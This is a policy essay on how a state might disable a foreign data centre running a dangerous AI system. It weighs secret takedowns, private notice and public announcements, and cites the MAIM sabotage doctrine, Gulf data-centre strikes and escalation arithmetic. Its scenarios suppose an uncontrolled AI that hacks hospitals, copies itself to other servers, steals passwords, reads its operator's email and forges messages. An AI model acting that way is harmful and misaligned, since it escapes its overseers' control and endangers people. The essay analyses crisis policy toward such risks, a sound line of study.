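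Amazon first said that "objects" had hit its data centres and caused "sparks and fire", but did not confirm an Iranian attack, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Late on 2 March it said that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites (Fortune, 2026), its first such statement according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune and Bloomberg both took their account of the damage from Amazon, not from either host government. Missiles were landing around Dubai that week and everyone could guess the cause, but a private company did much to decide when the public got an official explanation.

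It was less obvious whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) leaves this uncertain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then claimed that they had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and Amazon declined to comment. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Shared military and commercial use makes it easier for an attacker to call a commercial data centre a military target.

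Drones disrupted the Bahrain service again later in March. Amazon confirmed the disruption but did not give its location or describe any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In July the Revolutionary Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and Amazon, Bahrain and the United States stayed silent. The region had already been offline for months, so another outage could not confirm the claim. A host can keep quiet about a second attack much more easily than about the first if the site is already out of action.

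The Emirati and Bahraini sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that customers were permanently losing data. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, openly presented the strikes as retaliation in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). The damage lasted too long for a host to have passed it off as a brief technical problem, whatever the attacker had said.

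These events are good evidence about visibility but poor evidence about escalation. The United States was already bombing Iran, so nobody can tell which later American strikes, if any, were a response to Amazon's losses. The Gulf states were also under attack in many other places, and the data centres may have been a minor grievance. In peacetime, a strike on a single data centre would dominate the news, and the host would have to decide whether to start a conflict rather than expand one. Iran also wanted to punish its enemies, whereas a government that wanted to stop one dangerous AI system would have no reason to hit banks' servers. If it hit them by accident, it would have strong reason to say so.

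### National ambition and public anger

Some governments have staked a lot of prestige on AI. The Emirates spent years persuading Washington to sell them the best AI chips, and in May 2025 their leaders showed President Trump plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre complex. The Hindustan Times article reports that the Iranian strikes put those ambitions in doubt. OpenAI, which officials had announced as the first tenant, still hadn't signed a lease by September.

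That is evidence of what Emirati leaders want. It reveals little about national pride among residents, most of whom are foreign citizens.

The evidence is mixed on how seriously China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If that is right, losing an AGI project might be a smaller blow to national ambition in China than in the United States. Losing a site that also ran payment systems or factory software could be worse.

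Chinese people seem to like AI, but they might not feel insulted if a foreign government took down a data centre that runs it. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubts that the American public cares much about using AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, and expects it to care far more about avoiding a nuclear war.

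The rest is mostly conjecture. People might see a national AI company as they see a space programme, and be furious if a foreign government wrecked its work. Or they might see its data centres mainly as buildings that push up their electricity bills, and care less. Many Americans have campaigned against data centres near their homes, though some of them would surely object to a foreign attack on one. The Belgrade embassy bombing killed people in a building that represented China. A takedown with no deaths, at a site few had heard of, would give people less reason to protest.

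Public anger over a data-centre takedown may depend more on people's reliance on the services than on national pride. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, raises the possibility that much of the economy will come to rely on a few dozen huge data-centre campuses. If one failed, people would lose services they use every day, which could anger even those who aren't nationalists. The institute also notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, where only the most aggressive attacks could reach them. A physical strike there would cross a threshold that both governments take very seriously.

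Leaders might want to respond even if their publics were indifferent. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six exercises that the RAND Corporation ran in 2025, in which participants played the US president's top security advisers. In the scenario, China had a powerful new AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, and cyberattacks were hitting American banks and factories. The players couldn't tell whether the Chinese state, an AI system beyond its operators' control or a third party was responsible. Many still favoured aggressive measures, including sabotaging the Chinese system, because they feared a lasting loss of power if they waited.

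This result weakens the case for relying on uncertainty to restrain a host. Unlike the survey respondents who held back when in doubt, the players thought their chance to act was disappearing. The result probably overstates how strongly officials would react to one disabled data centre, because the players knew it was a game and the scenario involved attacks across the whole economy.

### Announcing a readiness to sabotage

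Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival, either because the rival might dominate them or because it might lose control of its AI. The prospect of sabotage would then make each state hesitate to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM differs from most earlier examples of secret operations because the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent the dangerous project from going ahead.

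"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Next come physical attacks, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. This would make a takedown less provocative and mean fewer neighbours saw it, though a huge isolated complex is easy to find from space.

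For deterrence to work, they write, each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". Everyone has to know about it, and know that everyone else knows, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. But they also like covert attacks because some leave few signs and can disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". These aims conflict, because a target that thinks its training run failed by accident has no reason to stop, even though it also has no reason to feel insulted.

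The proposal could satisfy both aims if governments knew about the sabotage and their publics didn't. Two rivals might discuss in private which projects they would disable, and each would then recognise a suspicious failure as sabotage. It would be an open secret, like the Soviet pilots over Korea. But a policy is hard to keep out of the newspapers if a rival's whole leadership has to be convinced of it, and a democracy might have to debate it. Once the policy was public, people would see a failed data centre as a threat carried out, and they would suspect the state with the policy whatever it said.

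Delaney suggests that gradual escalation could itself show where a state's limits are. In his example, China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time for negotiations before anything worse happened. But the second step on his list, sabotage that nobody can attribute, would make a poor warning because the Americans wouldn't know whom to negotiate with. For the warning to work, China would have to leave some evidence or tell American leaders privately.

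### Why critics expect retaliation

The most direct objection to MAIM is that the target might hit back. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney take the 2018 US nuclear posture review to mean that the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to take that possibility seriously, even if it seemed remote, and might decide that living with American superiority in AI was less dangerous.

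They also describe an alternative American strategy of promising massive retaliation in advance, hardening AI projects against attack and making them difficult to spy on. The promise might deter an attack, but if it failed, the president would be stuck with a clear public red line.

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it would not. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. These figures are one researcher's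 judgement.

He expects restraint partly because it needn't look like surrender. The US government could claim that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. This would save face much as Syria's story about an empty building did, and the claim might even be partly true. He also warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a target might see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

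MIRI's essay focuses more on the risk that sabotage would fail. According to the essay, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer that detects an attack can switch off the power before the damage spreads. Sabotage would then only delay a project, and the attacker would have to repeat it or use open force, with serious diplomatic consequences. The essay also argues that nobody can define a clear limit for AI progress or reliably monitor whether a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks, quoted in the essay, says one such limit would be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which rivals would probably have months to spot.

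In the tabletop exercises the essay mentions, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued their AI projects at a slower pace. This is mildly reassuring about escalation but casts doubt on whether sabotage works. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the two countries formally. In a one-off game, mutual sabotage was the equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. The rivalry became less stable when the model allowed for repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes or new superweapons. Shared dangers such as a loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

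A host could also make itself less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying on winning the race. A government whose services came back within an hour would find it easier to dismiss an attack as minor. But resilience would hinder an acting state that had to stop a dangerous system, and push it towards more destructive methods.

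The CNAS report comes closest to treating intervention as a practical policy question. Collins (2026) gave it a headline that sounds like a call for war, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, but none of the report's nine recommendations is to bomb anything. One is that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to create diplomatic channels for discussing AGI with allies and with China. Chinese readers may well see the headline and never read the recommendations, so press coverage could create a public threat that no government has made.

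CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. The acting state might then believe it had stopped a catastrophe days before it happened, while the host's leaders believed their engineers had been running an ordinary training job. Any explanation, public or private, would have to persuade those leaders that the danger had been real.

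## Quiet, privately notified and announced takedowns compared

A state that can explain why it disabled a foreign data centre still has to decide whether to tell the host government, the public, both or neither.

| Option | Does the acting state tell the host government? | Does it tell the public? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret takedown | No | No | Stuxnet |
| Private notice | Yes | No | al-Kibar, 2007 |
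| Full announcement | Yes | Yes | India's raid across the Line of Control, 2016 |
| Announcement without notice | No | Yes | Osirak, 1981 |

After the strike on al-Kibar, Olmert reportedly asked Turkey's prime minister to tell Assad that Israel planned no further attacks and wouldn't publicise this one if Assad didn't. The Indian general who announced the 2016 raid said he had already informed his Pakistani counterpart.

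Announcing a takedown without first telling the host is the hardest option to defend. The host's leaders would learn of it from television while reporters were already asking how they would respond. An acting state might still do it if it thought the host government was deliberately using the dangerous system, or if it couldn't reach anyone in charge. But a phone call ten minutes before the broadcast would reveal very little, so it will nearly always be better to notify the host privately and then announce the takedown.

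The acting state also has to choose when to give notice. A warning beforehand lets the host evacuate the building or shut the system down itself, and a shutdown by the host would be the best outcome for everyone. But it also lets the host move the system elsewhere or put people in the way, as Elliott Abrams feared Assad would do with a kindergarten. An AI system that could read its operator's email might also learn of the warning. Notifying the host after the operation avoids these problems, but by then the host can no longer prevent it.

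### How likely exposure has to be

Secrecy is risky because the acting state may do worse if the secret comes out than if it had announced the takedown at the start. Let the expected retaliation, meaning its likelihood times its intensity, be *S* if the takedown stays secret, *E* if the acting state hides it but it later comes out, and *A* if the acting state announces it. (This *A* is not the domestic cost of inaction in the earlier inequality.) *S* is above zero because the host's leaders may find out for themselves and respond quietly.

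If *p* is the chance of exposure, an acting state that tries to keep the secret should expect retaliation of

$$(1-p)S + pE$$

Secrecy is less escalatory than an announcement if this is smaller than *A*. When *E* is above *S*, that means

$$p < \frac{A-S}{E-S}$$

In an invented example, *S* is 2, *A* is 8 and *E* is 12. The threshold is 6 divided by 10, so secrecy is less escalatory than an announcement if the chance of exposure is below 60 per cent. If exposure would make the host much angrier and *E* is 20, the threshold falls to 6 divided by 18, or about 33 per cent. At an even chance of exposure, the expected escalation from secrecy is 7 in the first case and 11 in the second, compared with 8 from an announcement.

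Changing the other inputs moves the threshold as well. All of these figures are invented.

| *S* (stays secret) | *A* (announced) | *E* (exposed) | Secrecy is less escalatory if the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | Below 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | Below 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | Below 20% |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | Below 43% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Anything at all |

In the bottom row, exposure provokes less retaliation than an announcement would have, so the acting state loses nothing by trying to hide. There is some evidence for this. Eisenhower's admission in the U-2 affair seems to have done more damage abroad than the lie before it, though this is weaker evidence because the spy plane had destroyed nothing. Respondents in the tanker experiment also wanted a milder response after a denial that they had reason to doubt.

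*E* is the least known input. The denial experiments did not test an attack that the attacker first hid and somebody else then exposed, so nobody can say with confidence whether *E* is above or below *A*. *A* is nearly as uncertain, because no state is known to have announced in peacetime that it disabled another state's data centre to stop a dangerous AI system. *S* is hard to estimate because retaliation for a secret act may also be secret.

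The acting state probably knows most about *p*, since it knows which method it used and how many people were involved. Exposure should count only if it comes while people still care, so Israel's 2018 admission that it had bombed al-Kibar would not count.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. An expected retaliation of 8 could mean an 80 per cent chance of sanctions that do 10 units of harm, or an 8 per cent chance of a war that does 100. A government would be right to fear the risk of war more, even though the formula scores both at 8.

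### The restart problem

Most saboteurs are happy for the victim to believe the damage was an accident. With an uncontrolled AI system, that belief is a problem because engineers who hold it will repair the fault and switch the system back on, and they are likely to do so sooner if the disguise is more convincing.

MIRI's point that developers can restore a saved copy is therefore more serious here than in a race between rivals. Even a short delay may be useful when the system is already dangerous, but the restart could undo the whole operation. The operator would not know to look for copies on other machines, change passwords the system had stolen or warn anyone else, and might even give the restored system more computing power to catch up on lost work.

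The acting state would then have to try again. Suppose each secret takedown has a 30 per cent chance of exposure, well below the first example's threshold of 60 per cent. If the operator restarts the system twice and the acting state disables it three times, the chance that at least one takedown is exposed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, assuming the three are independent. In practice the engineers would be more suspicious each time, so the real figure would probably be higher. *S* would rise too, because leaders who know about the attacks have more reason to stop the next one.

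A state could try to warn the operator without admitting that it had shut the system down. It might send an anonymous report, apparently from a security researcher, saying that the system had been breaking into other companies' computers and listing where to find the traces. The engineers could then keep it switched off without knowing who had stopped it. This could work if they take an unsigned message seriously, but a detailed warning that arrives an hour after an unexplained outage would make the operator wonder how the sender knew.

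The problem is smaller if the takedown destroys the hardware, or if the operator already knew it had lost control and was trying to shut the system down. It hardly arises when the aim is only to slow a rival's training run.

### Private notice

A private message can tell the host not to restart the system without publicly humiliating its leaders. The best-known theoretical argument for such messages is Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). Audience costs usually count in favour of public threats, but Kurizaki added a second domestic audience, which will punish the threatened leader for giving in.

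A public threat is more believable than a private one but harder to accept, because the recipient cannot give way without his own voters knowing. Kurizaki found that these two effects can balance, so a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises the argument as states threatening in private to avoid arousing public feeling in the threatened country.

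Kurizaki's example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that the United States would mark the border on its own if a joint tribunal failed to settle it. The tribunal decided mostly in America's favour after the British judge sided with the three Americans. Canadians were furious with the judge, but the British government could present the result as a legal ruling. If Roosevelt had made the threat publicly, a compromise would have looked like a British surrender.

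A takedown differs from a threat because the acting state has already done the damage, so the host can't avoid it by giving way. But the acting state still wants the host to leave the system off and not retaliate, and both concessions are easier to make in private. The host can tell its public that it closed the site for safety checks, and by then that may well be true.

Private threats can carry some credibility, even though private messages are easy to send and adversaries lie to each other. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a government that isn't serious has a reason not to make one, even in private. In a survey experiment with American respondents, reported in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), private threats made a country seem more willing to fight,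 and public threats did so only slightly more.

This is an encouraging sign that the host would believe the acting state was serious, but the host might still doubt its explanation. A confession is convincing because it harms the state that makes it, but a guilty state has every reason to claim a good motive.

Private notice can go into the same calculation as the other options. Suppose that it leads to expected retaliation of 3 if the secret holds, slightly more than *S* because the host's leaders now know for certain who was responsible. If it leaks, expected retaliation is 9. The host helps to keep the secret, so the chance of a leak is 40 per cent, compared with a 50 per cent chance of exposure without its help. With the other values from the first example, the result is:

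| Option | Calculation | Expected retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret takedown | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 | 7 |
| Private notice | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 | 5.4 |
| Full announcement | 8 | 8 |

The 9 is the doubtful figure. It is lower than *E* on the assumption that leaders who received an honest explanation would be less angry. But those leaders would also have hidden an attack from their own citizens, and might have to respond harshly to show that they were not accomplices. If a leak led to expected retaliation of 20, the figure for private notice would be 9.8, worse than either alternative.

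### How a private notice can leak

Olmert's message to Assad seems to have worked partly because both men wanted silence. If a host leader doesn't want silence, a private message gives him a confession he can publish whenever it suits him. The acting state can reduce this risk by sending an envoy to speak in person and leave no document, but the host may record the conversation. The state therefore can't safely say anything in private that it couldn't defend in public.

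Factions inside the host government may have their own reasons to leak information. An event report from Tufts University on secret negotiations notes that relying too heavily on secrecy invites strategic leaks, both true and false. After a takedown, a general who wanted to retaliate might leak the acting state's confession but leave out the warning about the AI system. The acting state would then have to either deny something true or announce the full story late.

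Talks that start at a high level are less likely to stay private. For this reason, Katagiri and Min, who study private diplomacy, warned that direct talks between Trump and Kim Jong Un might be unwise. A call from one technical agency to another attracts little attention. But a technical agency can't promise that the generals won't retaliate, so a fairly senior official will have to hear about it within hours.

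### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed in principle on a channel for urgent messages about AI. On 25 September 2026, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. The Chinese statement, issued the next day, has nearly the same wording but uses the term "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

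The announcement left out most of what matters in an emergency. It gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

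Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The main result, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

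In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

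In all of these examples, one government warns the other about an AI system rather than admitting that it has broken into the other's data centre. The channel would probably be most useful before a takedown, when one state could ask the host to switch off its own system. If the host agreed, no attack would be needed. If it refused or didn't answer, the acting state could at least say that it had asked.

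Once the channel to Washington exists, however, failing to use it will look worse, because the host government would want to know why nobody called. The agreement covers only two governments, so other countries with large data centres would still have no such channel.

China might also dismiss the warning. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway systems as academic and preferred to discuss American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Alarm in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 seems to have made the risk feel less theoretical.

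The suspicion persists, and Washington gives Beijing reasons for it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If the United States disabled a Chinese system and explained that it had been dangerous, Chinese officials could reasonably see this as part of the same effort to keep China behind in AI.

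Evidence would help persuade the host, but a state that learned about the danger by spying would have to reveal how it knew. The most persuasive notice would therefore make a claim the host could check against its own records, such as that the system had copied itself to a particular server at a particular time. The host's engineers could then verify it without trusting the sender.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy, in which AI inspectors check a site and report only whether it is breaking agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. They also mention off-switches that several states could use together. The host would have consented to such a switch in advance, so a shutdown would be much less insulting. Both ideas need a kind of cooperation that the two governments have barely begun.

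### The case for announcing

A state that announces a takedown can say that the danger was shared. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so the host's citizens had as much to fear as anyone. A state that acts secretly can't make this argument. But the argument only helps if people believe it, and respondents to Leal and Musgrave's survey cared less about the reason for a cyberattack than about the fact that it had happened. The explanation also insults the host by telling the world that it couldn't control its own machines. A government that might have admitted this privately could feel bound to deny it in public, and then to treat the takedown as unprovoked.

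The two raids on reactors suggest that openness does not necessarily bring third states onto the acting state's side. The Security Council condemned the raid on Osirak, which Israel announced, while the foreign reaction to the raid on al-Kibar, which Israel explained privately to a few governments, was muted. Openness was not the only difference, because Iraq had let international inspectors into its reactor and Syria had hidden its own. Still, al-Kibar shows that an acting state can seek foreign support without announcing the operation publicly.

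A public admission removes the danger that the host will blame the wrong country. Private notice removes it for the host's leaders, who decide on any retaliation, but their citizens still do not know who was responsible. If a crowd blamed an unpopular neighbour, the leaders would have to calm it without saying how they knew the neighbour was innocent. They could lie and say that no foreign enemy was involved, or they could say that the investigation had cleared the neighbour, which might be enough.

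International law gives the strongest formal reason for disclosure. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it immediately to the Security Council, and these reports normally become public. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a report as one sign that the United States had not believed it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. A state that bombed a data centre, said nothing and claimed self-defence only after being caught would have a weaker case.

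The duty applies only to a state that claims self-defence, and a runaway AI system may not amount to an armed attack by anyone, let alone by the host. A brief cyber operation may not be a use of force either. The acting state might instead call the operation a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that answers another state's breach of its obligations. Articles adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 require a state planning countermeasures to first call on the other state to comply and notify it of the plan, with an exception for urgent measures. The notice goes to the government, not the public, so the rule fits private notification better than an announcement. The acting state could use this justification only if the host had broken an obligation, for example by knowingly letting the system attack others.

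The democratic argument against secrecy is harder to answer. People have a claim to know when an AI system has threatened their hospitals, savings or lives, and voters in the acting state have a claim to know that their government attacked another country. Secrecy also lets governments escape blame for mistakes, such as destroying a harmless system on bad intelligence. And a takedown that nobody hears about won't persuade other companies to be more careful.

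Governments can meet part of this claim without naming the data centre or the state that disabled it. If copies of the system might have spread, security agencies can publish what to look for, as they already do with malicious software. Governments can also brief legislators in secret, as the intelligence committees in the United States would normally expect. The acting state could decide beforehand to publish an account after a fixed period, perhaps a year, when the host would be under less pressure to respond. The Tufts University report notes that secrecy that lasts too long can leave domestic audiences feeling blindsided. These measures don't fully satisfy someone who thinks citizens should be able to judge an attack when it happens. A government that chooses private notice accepts less accountability in return for a lower risk of conflict.

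### A six-hour outage in a rival's data centre

Suppose an AI agent in a Chinese data centre is breaking into hospital computers abroad, and an American cyber operation stops its servers for six hours without damaging them. The outage kills nobody and could be mistaken for a technical fault for several days. Judged by the threshold formula alone, keeping the operation secret looks attractive.

After a quiet takedown, engineers would probably have the servers running again the same afternoon with the agent still on them, so the United States would gain only six hours. Announcing the operation would solve that problem but create a larger one, because Chinese leaders would have to respond to a public attack on Chinese soil. If the operation stayed quiet, they could describe the outage as maintenance.

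Private notice seems clearly best here, preferably after an earlier request to shut the agent down. The message should be short and arrive before the restart. It should say which system was dangerous, where the host can find the evidence, that the operation is over, and that Washington will not speak about it first. An AI system able to break into hospitals might also forge an email, so an ambassador should deliver the message or confirm it by voice.

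This plan would reveal that the United States could get into the data centre, and China would then block that access. American intelligence officials would hate that. They might argue for staying silent and watching whether the agent came back, which is defensible if the agent is only a nuisance. The plan is also weaker during a crisis over Taiwan, when Chinese leaders might take the message as a trick to cover the start of a wider attack. They would be even more likely to suspect one if they found the intrusion themselves.

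### A missile strike on a site with foreign customers

Now suppose the acting state fires missiles at a data centre in a small country because the system inside has resisted every attempt to shut it down remotely. An American company owns the building, and banks in a dozen countries depend on it. Footage of the explosion spreads online within minutes.

Private notice can't keep this missile strike secret. The acting state could still refuse to say who fired the missiles, and if *E* is lower than *A*, silence would lead to less retaliation even in this case. But radar and satellite data would probably identify the attacker soon, at least to the United States. Until then, the host, the owner's government and the customers of a dozen banks would all be looking for a culprit, with no reason to think the attack was over. By staying silent, the acting state would also withhold the one fact that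 might make the strike look less hostile.

A full announcement is probably the least bad choice, though this is much less certain than for the six-hour outage. The acting state could warn the host shortly beforehand so that the staff could leave. In June 2025 Iran gave notice before it fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning. But the two sides were already looking for a way to end that fighting, so a peacetime host would be unlikely to be as grateful.

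After the strike, the acting state should call the host's leaders and the governments of the owner and main customers before it speaks in public. It could let the host make the first statement, avoid boasting in its own and offer to pay for the damage. This offer would matter especially to the banks, which had nothing to do with the AI system. The acting state would also need the owner's help immediately, because a cloud company that loses one site normally restores its customers' data and software from copies held elsewhere, one of which could contain the system the missiles were meant to stop.
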